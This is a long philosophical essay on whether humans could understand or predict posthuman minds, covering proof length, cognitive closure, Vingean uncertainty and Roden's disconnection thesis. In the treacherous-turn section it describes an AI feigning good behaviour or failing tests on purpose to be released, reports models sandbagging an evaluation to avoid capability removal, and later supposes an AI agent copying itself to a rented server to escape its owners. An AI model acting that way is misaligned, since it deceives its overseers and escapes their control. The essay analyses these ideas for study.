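A posthuman might hand over a proof with a billion elementary steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. A reader who checked one step a second for eight hours every day would need about ninety-five years to finish. If she made one slip in every million steps, she would make about a thousand slips.

A reader who checks every step of a very long proof without making a mistake has excellent grounds for believing the theorem, but she may have no idea why it is true. In that case she could not say which steps mattered, whether the method would work on a similar problem, or what would go wrong if someone dropped an assumption. People usually mean these abilities when they say that a mathematician understands a proof. A thousand readers working in parallel could finish in five weeks, but they would be even less likely to understand the proof.

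A concept that makes most of the steps unnecessary can help her. Adding up the whole numbers from one to a billion takes almost a billion additions, or another ninety-five years at the same pace. But pairing the first number with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on gives 500 million pairs that each add up to 1,000,000,001, so the answer is 500,000,000,500,000,000. A child can follow this in a few minutes and will understand the sum better than the person who did every addition.

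A concept sometimes shortens only part of the work of understanding something. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any flat map can be colored with four colors so that no two neighboring countries share a color. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries, and they used a computer to check that none of these could appear in a smallest map needing five colors. A person can learn the strategy in an afternoon, but most people have to trust the computer for the individual cases. They can understand why the method works without having a short explanation of why every case comes out as it does.

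Some long proofs may also have no shortcut. In a formal system rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, no computable formula can use the length of a theorem to set an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. With such a formula, a machine could determine whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to the limit, but the work of Turing and Alonzo Church in 1936 rules that out. So some theorems that fit on one line have no proof in the system that a person could read in a lifetime. A stronger system may allow shorter proofs of some of these theorems, but it will have other short theorems with very long proofs.

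Patternless data impose a similar limit. Fewer than one in a million strings of zeros and ones of a given length have a description more than twenty digits shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. This supports the universality claim in one respect, since a posthuman could not compress a patternless string either, though it could remember more of it. The hard cases for people lie in between, where a concept shortens the work only for a mind that can hold more at once than a person can.

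### Ideas that must be held all at once

Russell Blackford, the philosopher who had interviewed Egan, posted the passage about the Amiga on his blog as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) and invited readers to discuss it. One reader, Harald Striepe, replied that conscious understanding requires some simultaneous modeling, and therefore enough working memory to grasp complex relationships. A reader can store any number of facts in a notebook but still has to bring them together in her head to understand them.

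Psychologists have measured this limit. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs of several interacting factors. The effect of each factor depended on all the others, so people could not easily break the problems into smaller ones. Accuracy and speed fell when the number of factors rose from three to four, and with five, participants did no better than chance.

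People usually get around the limit by *chunking*, which means treating several familiar items as one. A beginner reads a word letter by letter, while a practiced reader takes it in whole. Chunking works well when the relations inside a chunk can be ignored for the moment. It would fail for an idea in which forty things affected one another and none could be set aside. Nobody has shown that posthumans would need such ideas. But if they did, more paper would help a human reader little, and the ability to hold such ideas in mind is probably the best candidate for the missing capacity that Vinge never named.

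*SINGULARITY ANALYSIS* (Yudkowsky, 1998) contains another candidate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who also took part in Hanson's discussion, compared people writing software to someone trying to learn geometry without a visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight. He imagined a mind with a "codic cortex", which would perceive the workings of a program as directly as people perceive shapes. Such a mind would write better software, but it is less clear that people would be unable to understand its programs, and Yudkowsky said that he was not arguing for unknowability. Bernard Morin, a French mathematician who had been blind since childhood, helped work out how to turn a sphere inside out, a problem that sighted people find very hard to picture. Morin still had a visual cortex, so he is not quite a counterexample, but his case suggests that reasoning can make up for a missing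 form of perception more often than one might expect.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that human understanding has permanent limits, and he argued for one of them in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if that mind's procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to grasping it. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that are closed to rats, and humans things that are closed to monkeys, and McGinn sees no reason why the series should end with humans. Closure is a limit of the mind, so something could be closed to us without being supernatural, a possibility that Deutsch's dilemma leaves out.

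McGinn's main example is consciousness. He believes that some natural property of the brain explains it and that people cannot discover which, though a mind built differently might find the answer easy. People can observe their experiences only through introspection and the brain only through perception, so neither faculty shows them how the two are connected. Scientists can infer hidden causes from what they perceive, but McGinn thinks that inferences from physical observations will only ever introduce more physical properties of the same general sort, which leave the connection to experience as puzzling as before.

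The step about inference is the weakest. Physicists have repeatedly introduced concepts, such as fields and quantum states, that are unlike anything they perceive, and it is hard to know in advance what the next one will explain. The general case for closure also relies on a comparison with animals, much as Vinge's did, and Hanson's objection to the goldfish comparison applies to rats and monkeys too. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) the philosopher Daniel Dennett added that a monkey which cannot understand electrons is not baffled by them, because it cannot understand the questions either. People do understand the questions that McGinn thinks they can never answer, so their position is very different from the monkey's.

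Dennett's reply is less reassuring about posthumans, because the worry is partly about questions that people cannot pose and would not notice they were unable to pose. Vinge recalled having suggested, perhaps through one of his characters, that after the singularity any goal that humans could state and objectively measure would be attainable. The next line was a joke, "So, what do you do after that, Human?" He accepted that some statable goals would remain impossible. But posthumans who had achieved all the goals that humans could state might care mostly about other things, which humans could not have stated.

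For his intuitions against Hanson, Vinge drew on distributed systems, in which many processors share the work and none directs the rest. In a message that September, he judged that the most likely future was a very sudden transition based on "fine-grained distribution". Such a system would be hard to explain, because people usually explain a machine by saying what each part is for, and here the parts might have no fixed jobs. But economists understand a good deal about markets, in which millions of people act without a director, by studying prices and quantities without tracing every purchase. Humans might be able to study a distributed mind in the same way, and they would then understand its broad behavior but miss nearly all of the detail.

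### One person and humanity as a whole

Hanson conceded that individuals may have limits on the complexity they can handle, but he denied that humanity as a whole has any. Groups already understand things that none of their members do. In his July message, he claimed that, given enough people and time, "we can compute and understand just about anything important".

The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry, is a well-known example of such shared understanding in mathematics. Its original proof ran to more than ten thousand pages, spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. Very few people have ever understood the whole proof well, and some of them have spent decades writing a shorter version, partly for fear that the knowledge would die with them. Mathematicians could still use the result.

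For many purposes, humanity would need to understand posthumans only in this way. Engineers could use a posthuman device if one team understood its power supply and another its controls. Judging whether posthuman lives are good is harder to divide up, because someone has to weigh the parts against each other. That person must either understand the parts or trust summaries of them.

Yudkowsky doubted that having many minds could make up for lacking a concept. He wrote that six billion people might know a trillion words between them and still be outdone by an AI that had heard only a hundred words but had worked out the concept of a letter. One mind might therefore discover a concept that a whole civilization had missed, but the civilization might still be able to understand it, since nearly everyone can learn what a letter is once somebody points it out.

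Whether humans understood posthumans would then depend largely on whether the posthumans were willing to teach them and to wait for them. Egan's claim about his old Amiga had one exception, which was that it could not respond to outside events in real time. Sullivan compared a human student of superhuman minds to an early personal-computer chip trying to break codes that a far more advanced chip changes every day. The old chip would eventually break a code, and he insisted that this would still be understanding, even if the code was out of date by then. Humans who studied posthumans at that pace might learn a great deal about what the posthumans had been doing a century earlier.

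## Whether beings we do not understand can still be predicted

Understanding posthumans a century late would not help anyone decide whether to create them. That decision requires a forecast, and several of Vinge's critics thought people could make useful forecasts about posthumans without being able to follow their thoughts.

### If nobody could predict anything

In the 1998 exchange that Hanson organized, Bostrom pointed out that calling the world after the singularity unpredictable is a very strong claim. It means that people know little about that world and could not find out more. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not anticipate how their actions would affect what came after.

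This consequence follows only if the ignorance is nearly total. Someone choosing between a cautious plan and a reckless one needs to believe only that

P(good outcome | cautious plan) > P(good outcome | reckless plan),

which she may have grounds for even if she cannot describe a single outcome in detail. Vinding (2022), in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*, gives the example of chess. Nobody can foresee how a game will unfold, but it is nearly always a good policy not to lose pieces without good reason. Players learned such rules from a great many finished games, though, and nobody has seen a singularity finish. People who wanted to steer one would have to get their rules from somewhere else.

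Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also commented in 1998, used the laws of nature to make predictions about posthumans. He thought that an event is predictable to some degree whenever there is reason to consider some possible futures more likely than others. Einstein's theory of relativity makes it very likely that nobody, including posthumans, can send a signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists used facts known since the 1920s to prove that quantum mechanics rules out any machine that copies unknown quantum states. People can therefore discover limits on posthuman technology without knowing what that technology will be. Nielsen was less sure that anyone could say much about posthuman politics or society.

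Bostrom made a bolder prediction, that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were many competing posthumans, he thought economics could be used to predict some of what they did. His most ambitious suggestion, the *track hypothesis*, was that the values of the first superintelligence would determine where the world ended up. A superintelligence would have technology powerful enough to make the world fit its values. Unless the people who built it made a serious mistake, it would share their values, and he saw no reason for it to change the most basic of them later. Each set of values has an end state, which Bostrom called an attractor, with as much as possible of whatever those values favor. The future would then have a fairly small number of tracks, and once events were on one of them, they would run to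 its end. Forecasting the end state would require working out what the most influential people will value when they build the first superintelligence.

The hypothesis depends on many assumptions, including that people can choose a machine's values. If they make a mistake, far more tracks are possible. Bostrom's example of a strange goal was turning the matter of the universe into park benches. He also granted that people might know the track and still be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure, or to imagine how such extreme bliss would feel. In that sense, he wrote, posthumans might be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, yet people could still usefully predict much of posthumans' behavior. But even a correct forecast of the end state would give people little information about the transition, which those alive at the time would have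 to live through.

### What insects know about people

Hal Finney (1998), a programmer known for his work on cryptography, tested the idea that posthumans would be to humans as humans are to insects. Insects probably understand nothing, but a butterfly's instincts let it find flowers, avoid predators and rest when it needs to, so they amount to a rough model of the world. Finney asked whether that model also predicts human behavior in as much detail as the butterfly needs.

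Finney thought insects' simple conclusions about humans work reasonably well. Butterflies keep away from large animals, which helps them avoid people who try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have done even better, thriving in close company with humans and often harming them. Finney argued that people might similarly draw some simple and correct conclusions about posthumans, even if posthuman mental life was far beyond anything they could imagine.

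His examples are mostly insects that have done well. The Rocky Mountain locust swarmed over much of the American West in the 1870s, but within about thirty years it had vanished, probably because settlers had plowed and irrigated the river valleys where it laid its eggs. A locust could flee from a farmer's boot, but it had no instinct for recognizing a plowed field as a threat to the species. The insects that thrive also got their good instincts through natural selection, as their less wary relatives died off over millions of years. People learn much faster, but they might not get many chances to learn from a mistake about posthumans.

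### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) divided believers in the singularity into three groups, which roughly match the three meanings of "singularity" that Bostrom had distinguished. Each group has a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. |
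| Event Horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make the future stranger than most science fiction. | The future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter minds. | The process runs away and quickly produces superintelligence. |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. The strong Event Horizon claim rules out forecasting the computers of 2099 by extending today's trends. Such a forecast also conflicts with the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, since progress would outpace the old trend once machines were driving it. Yudkowsky assigned Vinge to the Event Horizon school.

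That school's strong claim rests on an argument about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can predict all its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on a website about AI, accepts this and adds that Deep Blue's programmers had to give up their ability to foresee its moves in order to build a superhuman player.

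But they still knew that it would try to win. The companion entry, Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, gives that name to the state of someone facing a far more intelligent agent. She can be less sure of the agent's next move as it becomes more capable, but surer of the final result.

Chess ratings make this precise. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the standard system for the US Chess Federation. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

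E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. With a gap of 400 points, E = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. With a gap of 800 points, E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* expresses the 400-point gap as odds of ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again. The number 400 is a convention. According to course notes in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), the federation already treated 200 points as the width of a class of players, and Elo chose a scale on which a gap of that size gives the stronger player a score of about 75%.

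Real games are slightly less one-sided than the formula predicts. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that in 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, the higher-rated players scored 88.2%. The forecast is still good, given that the formula uses no information about openings, plans or positions and can be applied by someone who doesn't know how the pieces move.

A forecast of the whole game can be better than a forecast of any one move. Arbital explains this by imagining a second player, RandomBlue. In each position, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it has probably seen something you missed and your chances have got worse,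 whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your forecasts of single moves leave out your knowledge that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to a win. To work out the result from the moves alone, you would have to calculate where they all led.

### Where the chess analogy breaks

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives a more everyday example. A friend is driving you to the airport through a city you do not know. You cannot predict whether he will turn left or right at any junction, but you are confident that you will reach the airport. To be confident of this, you have to believe that he wants you to catch your flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. One reader of the essay saw nothing remarkable in this, because if a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, anyone can predict the temperature of the room, though not when the heating will come on.

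All these predictions depend on knowing the goal. The rules of chess define winning, and Yudkowsky says he can predict the result of Kasparov's games because he understands what Kasparov is trying to do. Without that knowledge, he could predict only that the game would end however Kasparov wanted it to. Similarly, a passenger who gets into a stranger's car by mistake can't tell where she is going from how well he drives. If the orthogonality thesis is right, and almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, then knowing how intelligent posthumans are would not be enough to work out what posthumans want.

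People can sometimes infer an agent's goal from what it has already brought about. A guest who cannot see the thermostat might infer its setting because the room always returns to 20 degrees. People can also recognize a means to a goal without knowing the goal. In an example from Arbital, people who find a huge alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Since a great many goals require energy and materials, it may be safer to predict that posthumans will gather both than to predict their purposes. Bostrom's expanding sphere is a forecast of this kind. But it leaves out what people would most want to know, which is whether posthumans would use the energy to run hospitals, make park benches or do something else.

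Inference works less well if posthumans want something that no human mind can grasp. People could then predict that posthumans would probably get what they wanted, but would have almost no idea what to expect. The chess example therefore shows that people can predict a stronger mind without understanding its methods, as long as they understand its aims. Understanding aims may be enough to predict the kind of superhuman that Vinge later found plausible, with a self no deeper than a human's but vastly better intuition.

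A chessboard is also a closed world in which small errors do not grow by themselves. In contrast, AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that uncertainty about the position of a pinball bouncing between disks grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after twelve bounces an error the size of an atom is as large as a disk. Greater intelligence would not remove this limit on prediction. A stronger mind is therefore less certain to get its way in the world than on a chessboard, though the limit matters most for plans made far in advance. A skilled pinball player cannot foresee the twelfth bounce, but she can keep the ball in play by reacting to each one.

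Finally, a rating summarizes past games. The first superintelligence would have no record except what its makers had seen it do, probably during testing.

### The treacherous turn

*Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), by the legal scholar John Danaher, examines how much such a record is worth. It compares a well-known argument about dangerous AI with a defense of belief in God.

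Many philosophers treat apparently pointless suffering as evidence that there is no God. When a deer burns to death in a forest fire and nobody ever finds out, its suffering seems to serve no purpose. They infer that it probably serves none, and that a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. *Skeptical theists* reply that human minds are too limited to draw this conclusion. They argue that people have no good reason to think the goods and evils they know of are representative of all that exist, so suffering that looks pointless may be necessary for some greater good.

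Danaher finds the same pattern in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Some critics had proposed testing an AI repeatedly in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaved well. Bostrom answered that an AI with hostile aims might behave well in order to be released, then turn on people once they could no longer stop it, which he called the "treacherous turn". The AI might also fail tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become. In both debates, people appeal to a mind greater than their own to argue that we can't infer how things are from how they seem.

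Critics of skeptical theism say that its doubts spread to everyday moral choices. They argue that a believer who has no idea which suffering serves a greater good should be unsure whether to help a child he finds tied to a tree, bleeding and close to death. Danaher suggests that suspicion of AI could spread in a similar way. If a machine can hide its intelligence, then for all anyone knows, a machine such as Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson is already doing so. He also compares Bostrom's position to David Hume's point that past sunrises do not prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. He draws two opposite conclusions and does not choose between them. One is that these results are absurd, so people should revise the idea of a treacherous turn and trust careful testing. The other is that the idea is right, so people should shut down all AI research, because they could never be sure that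 an AI's apparent benefits were real in the long run. In 1998 Bostrom had objected to the claim of unpredictability because it would leave people with no reason to try to influence what happens, and Danaher's argument implies that Bostrom's later work may raise much the same problem.

The best reply is that the treacherous turn depends on a motive anyone can understand, not on an inscrutable mind. An agent that wants to get out and knows it is being tested has a reason to behave well, whatever else it wants. Employers discount good manners at a job interview for the same reason, but they still trust other predictions based on past experience. The suspicion applies only to tests that the machine could recognize and had a reason to fake. Danaher notes that belief in an AI has far narrower implications than belief in a God who made and sustains everything. He adds that there is better reason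 to be skeptical about the machine, because observations of it in an artificial setting are weaker evidence about its aims than the whole of creation would be about God's.

The charge of absurdity has also weakened since he wrote. In 2024 Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, found that some language models deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead their developers to remove abilities from them. But Bostrom also suggested that a clever enough machine might disguise its inner workings from the people inspecting them. If no possible observation could count in a machine's favor, the argument really would resemble skeptical theism.

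The comparison fits the strong unknowability claim better than it fits Bostrom's view. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Yudkowsky wrote that if superintelligent beings exterminated people, their reasons would be so compelling that the victims would agree if they became superintelligent too. He assumed that there are moral truths and that such beings would be better at discovering them. On that view, no atrocity could be evidence that posthumans had gone wrong, just as no suffering is evidence against God for the skeptical theist. Yudkowsky later gave up this view and became one of the best-known people arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

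### The Will of God

Anders Sandberg had made the religious comparison before the 1998 exchange, in a remark that two of the commentators quoted. He complained that many discussions stopped once someone said nobody could predict anything about the world after the singularity, just as believers end an inquiry by saying "It is the Will of God". He also thought this way of talking made the singularity seem all-powerful and inevitable, which left people feeling helpless. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* similarly argues that dire warnings only make AI seem inevitable.

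Other writers have compared the content of singularity beliefs with that of earlier religious and utopian hopes. David Brin placed Vinge's idea in a long tradition of hopes for transcendence, which people in the last century had placed in Marxism, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. He noticed that such hopes often come with contempt for existing society. But he still thought a singularity very likely because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept", which is a reason to hope for one but not evidence that it will happen. Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, thought the idea combined technological excitement with the essence of Christian hopes for the end of the world. He took its appeal as a reason to examine it more carefully, and argued on economic grounds that superintelligence would produce a surge of progress rather than a singularity.

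The religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci developed the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that popular writing on robotics and AI, by writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, shared themes with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts, including dissatisfaction with the present world, the expectation of a radically new one, and the promise of better bodies to live in there. The comparison fits writers who promise immortality in machines better than it fits Vinge, who worried that an immortal mind would have to outgrow the person it began as.

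In his reply to Brin, Vinge said he suspected that he had come to the subject hoping logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need, and that thinkers who deny such biases are at least deceiving themselves. He was strongly drawn to Yudkowsky's comment, which presented the singularity as both good and inevitable, and observed that this combination had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true. But he added that such claims are sometimes true, so people must watch what actually happens.

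A claim's origin does not settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler's belief that God had built the solar system on geometrical principles helped lead him both to a false theory of nested solids and to the correct laws of planetary motion, and people could tell which was right only by observation. The resemblance to religion still matters, because if people have often persuaded themselves that a transformed world was close, and have so far been wrong, a new argument for one deserves extra suspicion. In a comment on *The AI Messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader accepted that this history gives such arguments a low starting probability. The reader wrote that people who have heard many convincing arguments that proved wrong are often sensible to resist another, but that if they take this too far they will never trust their own reasoning.

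In a 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity a religious rather than a scientific vision, and said that scientists and engineers should help solve the world's problems instead of indulging in escapist fantasies. In the introduction to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he compared Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines with a prominent geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead.

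Time and money are limited, so it is fair to ask what people neglect while they think about superintelligence. Whether such thinking is a distraction depends on how likely superintelligence is, how soon it may come, and what anyone can do about it. The distraction objection works best against someone who holds the strong unknowability claim. If nobody can tell how present actions will affect the posthuman world, efforts to improve that world are wasted, and people would do better to work on hunger or disease, where they can see the results.

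## Roden's disconnection thesis

Vinge and most of his early critics assumed that posthumans would be far more intelligent than people, and argued about what would follow. David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University in Britain, wanted an account of posthumans that did not depend on that assumption. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), he proposed that a being becomes posthuman when technology enables it to live outside the system of people, tools and institutions that produced it. He developed the idea at book length in *Posthuman Life* (2014) and later came to doubt parts of it.

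### Posthumans without an intelligence explosion

Roden starts from *speculative posthumanism*, the claim that descendants of present-day humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. This is easier to defend than Vinge's prediction, because an intelligence explosion requires a method of producing intelligence that yields more intelligence when the method is improved. When Roden wrote, the only known way to produce a human-level mind was human reproduction, and he cited Chalmers's point that getting better at it would not make babies more intelligent. Speculative posthumanism could be true even if no such improvable method exists. Natural selection turned nonhuman creatures into humans, and Roden sees nothing special about the present that would rule out a comparable change involving technology.

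Roden chose the word "alteration" to include beings that had lost as much as they had gained. Bostrom, by contrast, had defined a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as cognition or healthy lifespan, that greatly exceeds anything people can attain without new technology. Roden's most familiar example is the Borg of *Star Trek*, a formidable collective of villains that suppresses its members' capacity for reflection and choice. It would be odd to call a member an enhanced human, but the collective is hardly human either.

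Danaher, who summarized part of the book for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, distinguishes Roden's position, speculative posthumanism, from two others with similar names. Transhumanists want to use technology to make people's lives longer, cleverer and happier, so they keep humanist values. Critical posthumanists, who work mostly in the humanities, deny that the human self was ever as unified and rational as humanists supposed. Speculative posthumanists claim only that technology could produce successors radically unlike us, and leave open whether that would be good. *Why Should We Become Posthuman* (Vaccari 2019) argues against transhumanists that posthumanity has no normative force in debates about enhancement, which Roden could accept without changing his definition.

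### The Wide Human

Roden distinguishes two senses of "human" to specify what posthumans would cease to be. The *narrow human* is the biological species *Homo sapiens*. The *Wide Human* is the network of people, tools, languages and institutions that depend on one another. Something belongs to this network as long as it depends on the network for its own continued functioning and contributes to the network's operation. Toothbrushes, mobile phones and domesticated animals are therefore wide humans, and people are human in both senses.

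People and their technology depend on each other. Cities and financial markets need people to run them, much as an animal needs its organs. But people also need their tools and institutions to do many of the things that distinguish them from other animals. No one could learn long division, for example, without a written system of numerals. Roden thinks this has been true throughout human evolution. When people began keeping animals for milk, the genes that let adults digest milk became an advantage. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has argued that the human talent for language arose similarly, because early humans who used symbols created a society that favored skill with symbols. If humanity has always been partly a product of its own technology, a posthuman would break away from the whole network of people, tools and institutions, not just from a species.

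Posthumans might also have no human parents. Roden therefore uses a notion of *wide descent*, which covers AI systems, synthetic organisms and uploads as well as children. An entity is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process with one of two causes:

- **Base clause:** a part of the Wide Human caused the process. That part may be biological, technological or a mixture.
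- **Recursive clause:** a wide human descendant caused the process.

Suppose a laboratory trains an AI system, that system designs a better one, and the better one designs a robot. The first system descends from humanity by the base clause, and the second system and the robot do so by the recursive clause. The chain can continue indefinitely, even though nothing in it has human genes.

Roden can then state the *disconnection thesis*. A wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if

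1. it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
2. it is a wide descendant of such a being.

The second condition covers later generations, who could not cease to belong to a network they had never been part of. It is slightly too broad, because if posthumans grew a baby from a stored human genome and sent her to live with a family on Earth, she would count as posthuman for the rest of her life.

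The Wide Human has been through revolutions before, such as the change from hunting to farming, but Roden holds that nobody has yet altered any part of it so that the part could function outside it. He describes a part that could do so as having gone "feral".

### A phone, a worm and an AI agent

Roden (2018) explains in *Disconnection at the Limit* that he allowed only agents to disconnect so that discarded phones would not count as posthumans. A phone in daily use belongs to the Wide Human because it needs chargers, masts and software updates, and it carries its owner's calls. Once the owner leaves it in a drawer for good, it contributes nothing, so by Roden's test it no longer belongs. It still isn't an agent, because it has no *functional autonomy*, which is the ability to exploit the world in order to survive while becoming useful to other things in turn. An agent in Roden's sense must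 be a self-maintaining system with some of this ability, though it need not have beliefs or a conscience. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy, and learning a skill increases it.

An escaped computer worm is a harder case. Conficker, which began spreading in late 2008, was still infecting machines ten years later. It copies itself and resists removal, so it has at least a little functional autonomy, and it does people no good. If ceasing to contribute were enough, it would be posthuman. But it runs only on computers that people build, power and connect, and it would disappear if they stopped. It has not gone feral, just as a tapeworm is useless to its host but still depends on it. The definition gives the right answer only if ceasing to belong means ceasing to depend, so Roden would probably do better to drop the requirement that wide humans contribute.

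An AI agent of 2026 can do far more than a computer worm. If it copied itself onto a rented server and paid the rent by selling software, it would escape its owners but still need its customers, the power company, technicians to replace failed disks, and factories to make chips. Roden wrote in 2013 that AI could not disconnect because people had to build and maintain it and human artifacts had to power it. AI systems now write much of the code for their successors, but they do not mine copper or run chip factories by themselves. In an argument about consciousness, *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) relies on the similar fact that current AI systems run on static hardware that does not produce and maintain itself as a living cell does.

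The runaway agent is therefore still a wide human, and would remain one even if it took over the power company. An AI that ruled the world through human employees would not have disconnected as long as it needed them. A colony of harmless, self-repairing robots on the Moon would have disconnected. Because disconnection means independence from people, it is a poor measure of an AI's power over them.

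Roden's definition also requires that technology make the independence possible. Pigs that escape from farms often breed successfully in the wild, and they have left the Wide Human as clearly as anything has, but they owe their success to traits inherited from wild boar. A pig that could survive in the forest only because someone had redesigned its immune system would be a better candidate for posthuman status, and might make the definition look rather broad.

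Independence is also an imperfect guide to strangeness. A town on Mars that could make everything it needed would arguably satisfy the definition, even if its inhabitants were exactly like people on Earth. Roden could reply that the settlers had taken a piece of the Wide Human with them, but would then have to say how much that piece must change before it becomes something else. *The King of Weird Futures*, Rick Searle's review of the book for Utopia or Dystopia, raises the opposite difficulty. Isolation produced new species on the Galápagos, but technology now develops quickly and worldwide. Searle expects the most disruptive changes to come from inside the Wide Human, which has far more resources than any enclave. If he is right, the strangest beings technology produces may never disconnect.

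### Independence and values

In Roden's published paper, the disconnection thesis concerns independence from people, and nothing follows from it about values. A group of uploads who moved to the asteroid belt, lived on sunlight, and spent their days playing Bach and worrying about their grandchildren on Earth would be posthuman. An AI that cared only about the pattern of Jupiter's moons would not be posthuman as long as it needed people to keep its power station running. The word "disconnection" is easily misread to mean that posthumans would be cut off from human values or human understanding. Roden is partly responsible for this misreading, because *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, an early abstract, used the name for the possibility that people could not understand posthuman lives or could not compare their value with that of human lives.

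Kasper Raus, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, wanted more on the related distinction between agency and moral agency. Posthumans could be agents in Roden's undemanding sense without being moral agents, and Raus thought an account of moral agency also had to cover motivation and emotion.

Values enter Roden's argument through the *posthuman impasse*, which Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, presented as a problem for transhumanists in particular. In its later and more general form, it has three premises:

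1. Present technical work may contribute to the creation of posthumans.
2. People have a duty to assess the consequences of their technical work, above all when the stakes are very high.
3. Posthumans might be so different from people that people could not assess whether posthuman lives were good.

Roden calls assessing posthumans "accounting" and ignoring them "discounting". If the premises are true, discounting is irresponsible, and accounting may be impossible.

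The third premise needs separate support, since beings can be independent without being hard to assess. Roden draws some of it from Vinge's suggestion that minds with very fast connections might have no lasting self. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued that the human sense of being someone, at a particular place and time, depends on having all one's senses and limbs in a single body. A swarm of many moving units might therefore have experiences that belonged to no one in particular, and might be unable to think of itself as having a life that could go well or badly. Liberal ethics gives great weight to each person's freedom to form and pursue her own idea of a good life, and it's unclear how that would apply to the swarm.

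Roden also takes an example from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which a system called Economics 2.0 replaces human markets. Software agents trade too quickly for anyone with a conscious point of view to keep up, and they pulverize inhabited planets for more productive uses. Stross can make this world dreadful because he is writing fiction, but Roden thinks that people who met real posthumans might not be able to judge so easily. They could not just assume that a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than a world of humans without posthumans.

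But Economics 2.0 is clearly very bad for the people on the planets, whatever it may be like for the software. The impasse affects only the assessment of the posthuman side, so people can still object to a plan that would kill them.

The impasse may also be avoidable. A drug company that cannot find out whether a new drug is safe has a duty to assess it and no means of doing so, but it can decide not to sell the drug. People who could not assess posthumans might similarly decide not to make any. To rule this out, Roden has to argue that they could not tell which technologies to avoid, as he does when discussing precaution.

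### No human essence

If there were a human essence, the impasse would have a simple solution. An essential property of humans is one that every human must have, so a being would become posthuman by losing such a property, and people could evaluate each route to posthumanity by asking how bad the loss would be. For example, someone who believed that humans are necessarily moral persons would know that one way to become posthuman is to stop being a person, and could count that as a clear loss without knowing anything else about the result. Roden calls this the *apophatic* method, after theologians who hold that people can describe God only by saying what He is not.

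Roden doubts that there is a human essence. Biologists explain new forms of life by pointing to differences between particular organisms and populations, without needing to assume that all members of a species share a fixed form. Many philosophers of biology treat a species as a single large individual, scattered over the Earth, with organisms as its parts. Roden treats the Wide Human the same way, so in a disconnection one individual splits off from another, as a new species does from an old one. His thesis allows for essences but makes them unnecessary. Critics had objected that without a human essence, posthumans would have nothing to differ from. Roden replied that differences can be significant without being essential, and Raus found this convincing.

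However, the apophatic method doesn't really need essences either. A woman who can no longer speak after a stroke is still human, and her loss is still bad. Whatever people think about human nature, they can list the capacities that a proposed change would remove and ask how much each matters. They might have no idea what posthumans would gain, so they could evaluate only the losses, but that is still much better than no evaluation.

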